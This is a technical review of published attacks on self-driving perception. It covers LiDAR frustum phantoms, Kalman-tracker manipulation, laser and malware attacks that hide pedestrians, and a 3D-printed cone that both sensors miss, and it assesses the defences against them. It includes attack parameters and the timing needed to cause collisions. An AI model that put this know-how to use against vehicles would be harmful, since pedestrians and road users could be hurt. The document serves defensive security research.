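Hallyburton and colleagues found the part of the frustum behind the real car especially vulnerable and left the explanation to future work. The frustum's shape may contribute, because it widens with distance and so can contain more of the fake points. Their random fake points had a sideways standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the points were centred on the midline of the example car's frustum, about 77% would fall inside it at 20 m and about 98% at 40 m.

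The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is. The required alignment is often present in traffic because cars in the same lane drive in line with each other. The laser could sit on the car ahead of the victim, on a taller vehicle in front of that car, or on a bridge over the lane. Hallyburton and colleagues placed their device behind a parked car, just high enough to reach a stationary LiDAR over its roof, and moved a cluster of fake points nearer and farther along the line. They repeated this while that car moved, but they did not test the attack on a moving victim, which nobody had yet fully managed to do.

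*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) uses the term "frustum attack" for a different attack, which hides a real object by removing or shifting its points in selected narrow angular slices.

### Success by number of points and distance

For the large simulated test, Hallyburton and colleagues used every car in KITTI's validation set that a model detected without an attack. They added between 2 and 200 fake points at positions from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. This produced about 11 million attacks per model and more than 75 million in total. The test covered three LiDAR-only models and four fusion models, but not Apollo.

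An attack could create a phantom, make the model miss the real car, or both. Hallyburton and colleagues call the combined error a translation, because the car seems to have moved. Frustum-PointNet is prone to translation errors because it outputs exactly one object for each camera box. In one scene, a car 25 m away returned 238 real points. After the researchers added 20 random points 7 m behind it, Frustum-PointNet detected a car at the fake position and none at the real one.

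When the real car was 15 to 40 m away, the researchers could create a phantom from nearly 100% of cars in all seven models. The same was true up to 60 m for every model except Frustum-ConvNet, which was less vulnerable between 40 and 60 m. Hiding the real car was harder, and at 35 m it was possible for about half of the cars in every model except EPNet.

These percentages describe the attacker's best case, because Hallyburton and colleagues counted a car as attackable if at least one tested combination of point count and distance worked. An attacker on the road cannot see the victim's detections or try hundreds of combinations on the same frame. The near-100% figure therefore does not measure how often a single combination chosen in advance would succeed.

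The paper's separate results for each distance are closer to what an attacker would experience. Attacks worked both in front of and behind the real car, and generally worked better when it was farther from the victim. They failed when the fake points were too near the real car, because the detector then merged them and the car into one object. An attacker would therefore have to start far enough from the real car to avoid this.

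More points helped only up to a limit. Two points could be enough at the best distance, and with 60 the share of attackable cars was already close to its maximum. For nearly all models and distances, the smallest number that worked averaged below 20. This average covers only cars for which some attack worked, so it doesn't mean that 20 points fool a model most of the time. At intermediate distances, fooling Frustum-PointNet took noticeably more points than fooling the other models.

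The fake points didn't need to resemble a car. On Frustum-PointNet, a random cloud worked about as well as points copied from a partly hidden car, though the copied points did slightly better at medium range. Results on the other models were similar. Random patterns had failed against Apollo in 2019, but those were tested on a different detector and placed very close to the victim. If a random cloud is enough, small errors in aiming the laser matter less.

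### How the published defences performed

CARLO rejects a car when too many laser beams pass through it, but it accepts nearly all of these phantoms. When the phantom stands behind a real car, the real car stops the beams from reaching the phantom's box, so few points appear behind the phantom and it passes CARLO's test for a solid object.

Hallyburton and colleagues tried 10, 60, 100 and 200 fake points at 5, 9, 12 and 16 m behind the real car, with nearly 25,000 attacks for each defence. They also tested ShadowCatcher. A solid object casts a "shadow", a region behind it that the laser cannot reach, and ShadowCatcher rejects detected objects whose shadow is abnormal.

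| Model | Phantoms that got past CARLO | Phantoms that got past ShadowCatcher | Real cars that ShadowCatcher removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum-PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

Every phantom in the CARLO test stood behind the real car, so the results do not establish that CARLO would miss a phantom in front of the car, the placement that later made Apollo brake. With a phantom in front, the beams that pass through its box continue to the real car and return points from behind the phantom, which is the pattern CARLO was built to catch.

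CARLO had other weaknesses, though. Against naive phantoms of 200 points at 30 m, it did little better than random guessing, because fewer beams cross a distant box. An attacker could also make CARLO delete real cars by adding fake points behind them, so that beams seemed to pass through the cars. With 200 fake points, this worked on more than 40% of cars 50 m away.

When the researchers built SVF into PointPillars, it let through 90.3% of frustum phantoms. SVF first scores the points from the LiDAR's own viewpoint, where the fake points overlap a real car and so look like part of a car.

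ShadowCatcher caught more phantoms in some models, but it also deleted most of the real vehicles, which makes it unusable in a car. Its developers had reported much better accuracy. Hallyburton and colleagues had no access to the original code, so they rebuilt the method themselves. They attribute the difference in accuracy to the original evaluation, which tuned parameters on the test data and used the true positions of objects instead of a detector's estimates. Their criticism is reasonable, but their rebuilt version may also differ from the original in ways that reduce its accuracy.

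The researchers did not run LIFE, a defence that compares LiDAR data with stereo camera images, but argued from its design that it would fail. LIFE matches objects after projecting the LiDAR points onto the image, where a frustum phantom lines up with a real car. It also computes some 3D points from the stereo pair and checks for LiDAR points at those positions, but these checks are too sparse to cover the empty space where the phantom appears. LIFE's own developers had reported that it misses fake points behind or very near real objects. The project page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher as beaten, but says only that the original work suggests the attack would also beat LIFE.

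### How moving points create a false speed

An isolated phantom may disappear before the planner acts on it, so Hallyburton and colleagues also attacked the tracker. Suppose the detector reports a phantom at 30 m and then, 0.2 seconds later, at 29 m. The tracker's Kalman filter estimates that the object is approaching at about 5 m/s. If the phantom moves 1.2 m closer in the next 0.2 seconds, the implied speed rises to 6 m/s, an acceleration of 5 m/s². The attacker controls both speed and acceleration by choosing how far to move the fake points each time.

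The tracker has a safeguard against implausible jumps. It predicts where each object should be and measures how far the new detection lies from the prediction:

g = zᵀ Q⁻¹ z

Here z is the difference between detection and prediction, and Q describes how uncertain that difference is. The tracker ignores a detection if g exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the 99% level. In one dimension, this threshold allows differences of up to about 2.6 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a fake detection could lie 1.3 m from the predicted position and still be accepted. It would then shift the next prediction in the direction the attacker wants.

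The first of two case studies was set at a large intersection, with a stationary car 35 m from the victim. The researchers injected ten clusters of 65 points behind the stationary car over two seconds, spaced so that the phantom seemed to accelerate towards the victim. Frustum-PointNet detected eight of the clusters, and the tracker accepted all eight. The filter then predicted a collision in just over one second.

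The second case involved adaptive cruise control on a highway, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s. This was a harder target because the tracker had already followed the car ahead for some time and would reject a large jump. The researchers injected five clusters of about 60 points over one second, each slightly farther beyond the real car. The track gradually followed the fake points, so the car ahead seemed to accelerate away. A cruise control system using this track would speed up and close in on the real car, which had kept a constant speed.

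Neither case included a planner or a working cruise control, so the dangerous reaction is inferred from the track. Both also depended on Frustum-PointNet, which allows only one object per camera box and therefore drops the real car when it accepts the phantom. The highway attack might not work on a stack that kept both detections, because it would still detect the real car.

### The emergency stop in Apollo

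Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on Apollo using the LGSVL simulator. They couldn't work out how to change the simulator's raw sensor data while it was running, so they altered a recording instead. They first let Apollo drive normally and recorded the data from a simulated 32-beam LiDAR and a camera. They then added the fake points to the recording and ran Apollo on it offline to get its detected obstacles and control commands. Finally, they sent those commands back to LGSVL and watched how the virtual car moved.

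In the scene, Apollo followed a car, and the attacker's vehicle was hidden in front of that car. Partway through the recording, fake points appeared between Apollo and the car ahead. Apollo detected them as a new, nearby obstacle, braked hard and stopped in the middle of the lane, even though the camera detector tracked the real car throughout.

The study did not measure a collision rate, and it describes only one successful scene, so it gives no rate of emergency stops either. In this report's terms, it was a replay test followed by a playback in the simulator. The control commands with and without the attack matched until Apollo began emergency braking, so the recorded data is a fair input up to that moment. After that, as in any replay test, the experiment cannot show whether Apollo would have kept detecting the phantom as the car slowed down, whether it would have recovered, or whether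 a following vehicle would have hit the car.

The Apollo scene also has no naive phantom for comparison, so it is impossible to know whether aligning the phantom with the real car made any difference. Apollo's default settings suggest that a LiDAR detection alone may make it brake.

Hallyburton and colleagues also wanted to put a phantom behind the real car and make it appear to rush towards Apollo. They dropped this plan because Apollo could barely perform evasive manoeuvres. It hardly reacted even when they drove a simulated car straight at it and supplied perfect perception data. The false collision from the tracking study may therefore be less dangerous in Apollo than in a stack that swerves, although Apollo's limited ability to avoid real cars is a more basic safety problem.

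### A later test with malware instead of a laser

Miroslav Pajic, whose Duke laboratory led the work, did not expect many people to set up lasers beside a highway to trick passing cars. He said in Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022) that the risk would be far higher for valuable military vehicles, and that hackers could target many cars at once if they created the false points without a laser.

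In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined that second possibility, with an attacker who has hidden malicious code in the LiDAR and can change its measurements before they reach the driving software. They tested Apollo 7.0 with camera-LiDAR fusion in CARLA, intercepting and altering the point clouds while Apollo drove, so the test was closed-loop, unlike the 2022 experiment.

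A naive phantom, placed without any knowledge of the scene, made Apollo, the stack driving the car, brake hard, even though fusion blocked such phantoms in Frustum-PointNet and AVOD. This result supplies the comparison missing from the earlier study and suggests that Apollo does not require a matching camera detection before it stops.

The researchers also stored a series of LiDAR frames and fed them to Apollo in reverse order. Apollo crashed into a stopped car even though the camera data was unaltered, so fusion failed to prevent a crash when only one sensor was under attack. This was a single demonstration without a collision rate, and malware can rewrite the whole point cloud, which is much more than the 2022 laser could do.

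### Giving the camera its own estimate of distance

The 2022 paper offered no tested defence of its own. In the university's announcement, Pajic suggested stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two overlapping views. Spencer Hallyburton, the lead author, said nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether stereo and LiDAR data agree, or what the car should do if they don't. Full protection would also require several stereo pairs around the vehicle.

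Hallyburton and colleagues developed two software defences in the malware study. The first monitors how much evidence each sensor contributes to a track. An ordinary tracker adds to a track's score when a detection matches it and subtracts when an expected detection is missing. If a sensor normally detects an object 90% of the time, a miss adds ln(1 − 0.9), or about −2.3, to the score. Suppose each matching LiDAR detection adds 3. The score of a naive phantom that the camera never detects then rises by 0.7 per frame, and the tracker eventually accepts it.

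The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects a track once the gap between the two scores becomes too large. In this example the gap grows by 5.3 per frame. A frustum phantom can avoid rejection because the camera's detections of the real car also support the phantom's track, so both scores rise together.

The second defence, T2T-3DLM, closes that gap by estimating each object's 3D position from a single camera image. It tracks the camera and LiDAR objects separately and combines them only if their positions agree. With the car at 30 m and the phantom at 10 m, the camera estimate would be much closer to 30 m, so the software could reject the match.

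The researchers tested both defences on recorded drives from KITTI and nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The table gives the KITTI results, which cover 36 scenes. A "false danger" means the attack made the software perceive an unsafe situation when the real one was safe.

| Tracking design | Naive phantom: scenes with a false danger | Frustum attack: scenes with a false danger | Frustum attack: extra missed objects per frame | Object removal: extra missed objects per frame |
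|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion | 56% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Fusion with the score monitor | 25% | 35% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| T2T-3DLM | 3% | 0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Ordinary fusion did much worse against naive phantoms in this study than the cascades did in 2022. The tracker used here, EagerMOT, can maintain a track from LiDAR detections alone, while a cascade discards LiDAR points outside a camera box. This difference matters more than whether the car has a camera.

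T2T-3DLM almost eliminated false dangers, but it did not restore the real cars. The frustum attack still added 0.41 missed objects per frame, and the safety measure does not count real dangers that the software fails to perceive. When the attacker erased an object from the LiDAR data, ordinary fusion missed only 0.06 more objects per frame because the camera could maintain the track, while fusion with T2T-3DLM missed 0.43 more. Both defences treat any object the sensors disagree on as fake and delete it, which removes phantoms but also much of the camera's ability to keep tracking a car hidden from the LiDAR.

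Cameras and LiDAR also disagree without any attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) criticises defences that treat a LiDAR object without a camera match as a sign of spoofing, since poor light or an obstruction can easily make a camera miss a real object. A car that rejects every such object will sometimes reject a pedestrian at night. These defences also miss an attacker who can fool the camera and the LiDAR together, because the two sensors then agree.

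Pajic also suggested that nearby cars share data. This could help where a single vehicle's sensors disagree, because a car in another lane views the scene from a different angle. Fake points that line up with a real car for the victim would not line up for the neighbour, and the neighbour's LiDAR would not record them unless the attacker had targeted it too. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) built on this idea with a method that uses LiDAR scans from neighbouring vehicles to detect spoofing and limit its effects. The method needs at least one suitably equipped car nearby with a view of the same place, so it would not help on an empty road.

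## Laser attacks that hide real obstacles, 2023

When a laser hides a real obstacle from the LiDAR, the camera still records it, and the driving stack has to act on the camera data without LiDAR support. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) created this situation with what they call the physical removal attack, which they tested on three camera-LiDAR fusion models and on Apollo in a simulator.

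In an earlier removal attack from 2017, Shin and colleagues blinded a whole sector of the LiDAR with strong light. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021), Hau, Co and colleagues proposed injecting fake points behind an object. LiDARs usually record one echo per direction by default, so each fake point replaces a real one on the object. Their attacker has to know roughly where the victim's detector will draw a box, which the 2023 attack does not require.

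### How a false echo erases a real one

The attack exploits two ordinary features of LiDAR systems. One is that a single pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and the wall behind it, and rotating LiDARs usually keep only the strongest, on the assumption that strong echoes come from nearby obstacles.

The sensor, its driver software and the driving stack all discard points that are too close. Measurements this close are unreliable, and some are reflections from rain or the car's own roof. Cao and colleagues found that the VLP-16 itself drops points closer than 40 cm. By default, Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 drop VLP-16 points closer than 90 cm.

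Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m away, so the real echo returns after 67 nanoseconds. The attacker sends a stronger pulse that arrives within the first 6 nanoseconds, as an echo from less than 90 cm away would. The LiDAR keeps the stronger pulse and discards the pedestrian's echo. Apollo then deletes the fake point because it is too close, which leaves the point cloud empty in that direction. Repeating this for every beam across a range of horizontal angles leaves a wedge with no points, not even from the road or the background.

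Hiding an obstacle requires less precision than creating a phantom, because the fake points do not have to form a shape and can appear at any distance below the largest threshold. Setting Apollo's threshold to zero would not stop the attack, because the sensor's internal threshold would remain. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR model and which family of driving software the car uses, but nothing about the detector, so this is a black-box attack.

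The attack also worked when the researchers set the VLP-16 to record the last echo, or both the last and the strongest, so recording more echoes did not prevent it. The researchers attribute this to the strength of the fake pulses. That explains the default mode well, but the result remains partly unexplained because in last-echo mode the sensor should still record the pedestrian's echo, which arrives after the fake one.

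### How much of the point cloud disappeared

Cao and colleagues measured the attack by the horizontal angle of the gap as seen from the LiDAR. Indoors, with the laser 2.5 m from a VLP-16, they reliably removed every point across about 45 degrees. The sensor records 80 points per degree, so they removed about 3,600 points. With the 2020 equipment, the figure was 200 points across 10 degrees.

The width of the gap in metres grows with distance:

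width = 2 × distance × sin(attack angle / 2)

A 45-degree gap is 7.7 m wide at a distance of 10 m, or about two traffic lanes. A 5-degree gap is 0.87 m wide at 10 m, just enough to cover a pedestrian, and 1.7 m wide at 20 m, almost the width of a car.

Outdoors, the attack weakened as the researchers moved the laser farther from the LiDAR, up to 10 m, the longest distance they tested. It also removed fewer points by day than by night, possibly because sunlight contains the infrared wavelength that the LiDAR uses.

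In one outdoor trial, a person walked past a parked car, 4 m from the LiDAR on its roof. The laser was 8 m from the LiDAR. While the person was inside the attacked region, between about 10 and 27 seconds into the recording, the number of points on them fell to zero and Autoware's clustering step found no obstacle.

Moving the LiDAR makes the laser harder to aim, so Cao and colleagues used a camera to track the sensor. They put the LiDAR first on a small robot that moved at 0.1 m/s near a pedestrian, then on a car that a person drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The car covered only the stretch from 5 m to 3 m before the cone, which takes about 1.4 seconds. The success rate appears to be the share of LiDAR sweeps that met each threshold:

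| Share of the obstacle's points removed | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| At least 95% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| At least 90% | 95.9% | 92.7% |

The often-quoted 92.7% therefore includes sweeps in which up to a tenth of the cone's points survived. These trials show that the laser can follow a slowly moving LiDAR, but they do not show how a driving stack would react, because no driving software controlled the car. *Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) extended removal attacks to newer LiDARs. *Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds* addressed attacks on faster vehicles.

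### How large a gap hides a pedestrian or a car

A detector can miss an object even when some of the object's LiDAR points remain. To measure this, Cao and colleagues selected 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, at distances of 6 to 28 m. They chose objects that Apollo had detected with high confidence, which made the test harder for the attacker. They then digitally removed points from the point cloud, widening the gap one degree at a time.

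| | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars: confidence falls below its threshold | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0: confidence falls below its threshold | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware: whole cluster disappears | 8° | 23° |
| All of the object's points disappear | 8° | 24° |

These angles are not a fair ranking of the detectors because the criterion for hiding an obstacle differed between them. Apollo accepts objects with a confidence as low as 0.1, while PointPillars requires 0.5 for vehicles and 0.6 for pedestrians. Apollo's low threshold, which led it to accept phantom objects in 2019, makes real obstacles harder to hide. For Autoware, the researchers used an even stricter criterion, requiring every point in the cluster to disappear.

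Apollo's result may also overstate the danger. The points left at the edge of a gap sometimes merged with a neighbouring obstacle or split into several small ones. Cao and colleagues assigned both cases a confidence of zero, but a planner could still brake for a misplaced or misshapen obstacle.

The angles combine vehicles at all distances, although distance greatly affects the angle a vehicle spans. The rear of a car 1.8 m wide spans 17 degrees at 6 m but less than 4 degrees at 28 m. The 24 degrees needed to erase every vehicle in the sample therefore reflects the nearest cars and those standing sideways. A 5-degree attack could hide many distant cars completely, but would no longer fully cover them as the victim approached.

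### Why the camera did not save the detection

Cao and colleagues tested Frustum-ConvNet, AVOD and Autoware's object-level fusion on the same 200 objects, removing LiDAR points but leaving the camera images unchanged. The table gives detection rates at each model's default setting.

| Object and attack angle | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no attack | 73% | 80% | 63% |
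| Pedestrian, 2° | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| Pedestrian, 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pedestrian, 8° | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Vehicle, no attack | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| Vehicle, 6° | 37% | 43% | 15% |
| Vehicle, 15° | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Vehicle, 24° | 6% | 8% | 0% |

The paper summarises this as a drop of 43% to 76%, but these are percentage points, which understate the relative loss. AVOD's pedestrian detection fell from 80% to 4% at 4 degrees, a drop of 76 points and a relative loss of 95%. On a more lenient measure, Frustum-ConvNet's pedestrian detection fell from 58.3% to 15.4%, a drop of about 43 points and a relative loss of 74%.

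Each model lost the obstacle because of its design. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera only to select the region to search. The network slides a series of smaller frustums through that region, combines the features of the LiDAR points inside them, and estimates the 3D box from those features (Wang and Jia, *Frustum ConvNet*, 2019). When the attack empties the frustum, the camera box still gives the pedestrian's direction, but the network has almost no points from which to estimate distance or shape.

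AVOD has more opportunity to use the image. According to Ku, Mozifian and colleagues (2017), in *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation*, camera and LiDAR features feed both the stage that proposes 3D regions and the stage that makes the final detection. An earlier network, MV3D, generated its proposals from the bird's-eye view of the point cloud alone, and *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020) credits AVOD with adding image features at that stage. AVOD's detection still collapsed even though both stages used image features, probably because of how it was trained. A car that is clearly visible in a KITTI image normally has LiDAR points too, so training would have done little to teach the network to detect cars from the image alone.

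Autoware's fusion rule explains its failure without any assumptions about training. As Cao and colleagues describe in their 2022 preprint, Autoware projects each LiDAR object onto the image and confirms it only if it overlaps a camera detection by at least 50%, so a camera detection alone cannot confirm an obstacle. Detection can fail even when some LiDAR points remain, because the shrunken LiDAR object no longer covers half of the camera's box. Even without an attack, the rule confirmed only 44% of vehicles that Apollo's detector had found with high confidence.

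The detections that survived suggest that the image still had some influence. The researchers counted a detection only if the predicted box overlapped the true one closely enough:

overlap score = volume inside both boxes / volume inside either box

A vehicle detection by Frustum-ConvNet or AVOD counted as correct only if its overlap score was at least 0.7. If a model predicts a 4 m long car with the right dimensions but places it 1 m too far ahead, the predicted and real boxes share 3 m of a combined 5 m. The score is 0.6, which counts as a miss even though a planner would brake for that car.

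Cao and colleagues also averaged the detection rates over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. By this average, Frustum-ConvNet still detected 29% of vehicles after the attack had removed all their points, compared with 6% at the default threshold. If the average covers nine equally spaced thresholds, the rates at the three strictest are at most 6% and the other six must average at least 40%, so at the loosest threshold the network still placed a box over at least 40% of the erased vehicles. It probably did so using the camera's region and stray points at its edges.

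The same calculation gives about 14% for AVOD. Autoware's rate was zero at every threshold. Image data can thus help a network output a box for a hidden car, though a badly placed one, whereas a hard matching rule discards the car completely. The researchers did not test whether a planner would respond to such a box.

None of the three models treats a camera detection alone as an obstacle. EagerMOT, the tracker in the malware study, can, and it missed few of the objects that the malware erased from its LiDAR data. The 2023 fusion test is strong evidence against designs that need LiDAR points to report an object, but it does not show that every fusion design fails.

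### Driving into a pedestrian and a stopped car

Cao and colleagues tested whether the missing detections cause crashes by running Apollo 5.0 in a closed-loop LGSVL simulation and removing LiDAR points from its input as it drove. The virtual car started 55 m from a crosswalk and accelerated towards 32 km/h on a single-lane road. A pedestrian or a stationary car was at one of five positions across the crosswalk. The laser was nearby, on the right-hand side of the road.

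The attack began when the car was 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 m from the obstacle, and removed a wedge of 5 or 10 degrees. With the two obstacles and five positions, this made 100 combinations. Without an attack, Apollo slowed down evenly and stopped more than 10 m before the obstacle, so it never reached the point where the 10 m attacks were to begin. This left 80 combinations in which the attack could have any effect. The study also did not test a stack that drives closer to obstacles before stopping.

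With the obstacle missing from the LiDAR data, Apollo accelerated when it should have slowed down. Cao and colleagues describe two runs on their project page, both with a 5-degree gap and an attack that began 30 m away. In one, a pedestrian reappeared when the car was 8 m away, and Apollo hit them at 26 km/h. In the other, a stationary car reappeared at 17 m, and Apollo hit it at 16 km/h.

The width formula explains why the car reappeared first. A 5-degree gap is 1.5 m wide at 17 m, so the sides of a normal car extend past it. At 8 m the gap is 0.7 m wide, about the width of a pedestrian. According to the paper, a collision was possible even when the obstacle was inside the attacked region for only 40% of the drive. Cao and colleagues published speed curves and videos of the runs but no collision rate, so the number of the 80 combinations that ended in a crash is unclear.

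The simulation gave the attacker two advantages. It assumed that every point in the wedge disappeared in every sweep, which the laser did not achieve on a moving car. It also placed the laser near the crosswalk and started the attack from at least 20 m away, although the outdoor measurements stopped at 10 m. An attacker could move the laser closer to the approaching car, but the researchers did not simulate this.

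LGSVL could not represent fine changes to the point cloud, so Cao and colleagues did not simulate gaps narrower than 5 degrees, and noise remained along the outer 1 or 2 degrees of each gap.

### How long the obstacle must stay hidden

A removal attack doesn't have to last until the impact. It only has to last until the car can no longer stop. If the obstacle reappears at distance d, a car moving at speed v with reaction delay t and braking deceleration a can stop in time only if:

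d > v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Cao and colleagues give a version without the delay, and print the inequality the wrong way round.

A car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) needs 13.6 m to stop if its software takes 0.3 seconds to react and its brakes slow it by 6 m/s². It covers 3.3 m before braking and 10.3 m while braking. To cause a collision, the attacker must keep the obstacle hidden until the car is closer than 13.6 m. If the obstacle reappears at 10 m, the car has 6.7 m left to brake and hits it at about 24 km/h.

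At 13.6 m, a 5-degree gap is 1.2 m wide. This hides a pedestrian but not the full width of a car, so the attack is much more dangerous to pedestrians. If the attack starts at 30 m, it must last about 1.5 seconds, or 15 sweeps at ten sweeps a second. In the 5 km/h trial, the laser removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of sweeps. If failures were independent, the chance of 15 successful sweeps in a row would be about 32%. A high success rate per sweep therefore does not guarantee a crash, although a single failure would not necessarily make the car brake.

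Apollo's own response contributed to the simulated crashes. By the same formula, a car with this delay and these brakes needs 9.3 m to stop from 32 km/h, so it could have stopped for the stationary car that reappeared at 17 m. It would still have hit the pedestrian who reappeared at 8 m, but at about 14 km/h instead of 26. The reported impact speeds imply that Apollo slowed by at most about 1.7 m/s² on average over the remaining distance in both runs, so it must have braked gently, reacted late, or both.

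### Whether the driving runs tested fusion

The crashes are evidence against fusion only if Apollo's camera detector was working and its results reached the fusion step. Cao and colleagues do not establish this. They describe how they changed the LiDAR data but report no camera detections from the runs. They also write that LGSVL fuses objects tracked separately by camera and LiDAR, but LGSVL supplies the sensor data, and any fusion would take place in Apollo.

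In LG Electronics' instructions for the simulator, *Running Apollo 5.0 with LGSVL Simulator* tells users to enable a single "Perception" module but does not specify whether this includes camera detection of obstacles. *Running latest Apollo with LGSVL Simulator*, which covers a later version of Apollo, warns that camera perception might not work yet.

Camera detection was at least possible with Apollo and LGSVL. In the 2021 study, Cao and colleagues ran Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL with both camera and LiDAR and checked the logs of both detection pipelines. No comparable check exists for the 2023 runs.

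An active camera might not have changed much. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL with 300 generated scenes for each sensor setup. The camera alone performed worst. Adding it to the LiDAR greatly reduced false detections but only modestly increased the share of real obstacles that Apollo found. Even with both sensors, Apollo detected pedestrians in a median of about 30% of frames, compared with 80% for cars. The generator searched for unusual scenes, so these detection rates are not typical, but they suggest that a camera in this simulator is a weak backup when the LiDAR misses an obstacle.

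The driving runs show that a gap in the LiDAR data can cause a vehicle running a full driving stack to crash, but they cannot show that fusion failed to prevent the crash. The evidence on fusion comes from the KITTI test, which used single frames and included no planner. A useful driving test would record the camera's detections during the attack and check whether the fusion step kept or discarded them.

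### Detecting the gap

Existing defences did not help, and CARLO made hiding slightly easier. Adding CARLO to PointPillars reduced the average attack angle needed to hide a vehicle from 8.8 to 8.0 degrees. When only a few points remained on a real car, CARLO sometimes classified it as fake and deleted it. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu had proposed a different defence, which looks for unexplained LiDAR shadows with stray points inside them. It detected none of the 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles from which the attack had removed every point, because no stray points remained.

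Cao and colleagues extended this idea into Fake Shadow Detection, which computes the shadow that each detected object should cast and subtracts it from the empty regions in the point cloud. It reports an attack if more than about 15 cubic metres of empty space remain. It caught 91.2% of 80 attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of 80 normal scenes. At that rate, a car whose LiDAR sweeps ten times a second would get nearly two false alarms every second. The method is also slow to compute.

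Their other method, azimuth-based detection, is much simpler. It sorts all points by horizontal angle and reports an attack if it finds a gap wider than 1 degree. A normal scene has some points from the road or background in nearly every direction, but the removal attack erases all the points in the directions it targets.

This method detected all 3,000 simulated attacks with gaps of 1 to 22 degrees and correctly classified 99.98% of about 7,480 normal KITTI scenes. On recordings from the real VLP-16, it correctly classified all 611 attacked scenes and all 75 normal ones. It took 7.9 milliseconds per scene. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes of driving. Requiring the gap to persist for several sweeps would probably remove many of these alarms.

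The method does not detect phantom objects, or removal attacks that shift points without leaving an empty sector. Cao and colleagues also did not test it against an attacker who tries to avoid leaving such a gap.

Neither method restores the hidden pedestrian. If the car brakes at every alarm, an attacker can stop it on an empty road by creating a gap. But azimuth-based detection also gives the gap's direction and width, which a fixed "either" or "both" rule lacks. The stack could accept camera detections alone inside the gap and keep its normal rule everywhere else. Cao and colleagues did not build or test this combination, which would depend on the camera detector finding the obstacle and estimating its distance without the LiDAR.

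## A 3D-printed traffic cone that both sensors miss, 2021

The laser and malware attacks described so far left the camera image unaltered, so some fusion rule could still have produced the right answer. In 2021, Cao and colleagues tried to remove that possibility with MSF-ADV, an attack that changes the shape of a traffic cone until both the camera and LiDAR detectors miss it. In a simulator, Apollo drove into such a cone in all 100 runs.

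### Why the attack changes the object's shape

Earlier attacks on driving software targeted one sensor at a time. A sticker or paint can fool a camera detector, but it barely changes the distances LiDAR measures. A laser can change the point cloud, but nobody had shown that it could also fool camera detectors. An attacker could combine a sticker with a laser, but this would cost more, be easier to notice and require precise timing.

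The cone's shape affects both the LiDAR and the camera. Moving a patch of its surface by 2 cm slightly changes the distances the LiDAR measures there, and changes the patch's shading and outline in the camera image. The attacker only has to leave the cone on the road, without aiming or synchronising anything.

Cao and colleagues did not change the cone's colour, because that would have made it more conspicuous and harder to print. They chose a cone because cones are small and common on roads, and real ones are often battered. To find out whether people would notice the altered shape, they showed rendered road scenes to 105 people with driving experience. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for a normal one. About 40% therefore rejected even the normal cone, probably because the rendering looked artificial, so the study is weak evidence of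 how drivers would react on a real road.

### Earlier objects that fool only LiDAR

MSF-ADV grew out of LiDAR-Adv, an attack on LiDAR alone. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) started with a cube and reshaped its surface until Apollo 2.0 no longer detected it. Using a physical object limits the attacker more than laser injection does, because every LiDAR point must lie where a beam meets a solid surface.

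The researchers tested 45 combinations of position and orientation. The attack succeeded in 71% of them with a 50 cm cube and in 51% with a 75 cm cube, perhaps because a larger object returns more points. A black-box version, which made random changes and kept the best results, succeeded in 62% and 36%, respectively. The method could also make Apollo mislabel an object, for example as a pedestrian.

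The researchers then 3D-printed one of their shapes and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo missed the printed object in all 36 frames, but it also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18 frames. The new shape may therefore not explain every miss.

Other researchers have also used physical objects to evade detection. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu and colleagues optimised an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car from LiDAR detectors. *OBJVanish* (2025) describes combinations of people and everyday objects that LiDAR detectors miss in simulation and in physical tests. Both attacks target LiDAR detectors, so a working camera could still reveal what those detectors miss.

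### Searching for a shape that both detectors miss

MSF-ADV represents the cone as a mesh, a surface made of small flat faces that meet at corner points called vertices. It keeps the faces connected as they were and moves only the vertices. The search looks for the mesh Sᵃ that solves this problem:

minimise the average over t in T of [ Lₐ(t(Sᵃ)) + λ × Lᵣ(Sᵃ, S) ]

subject to Δ(Sᵃ, S) ≤ ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

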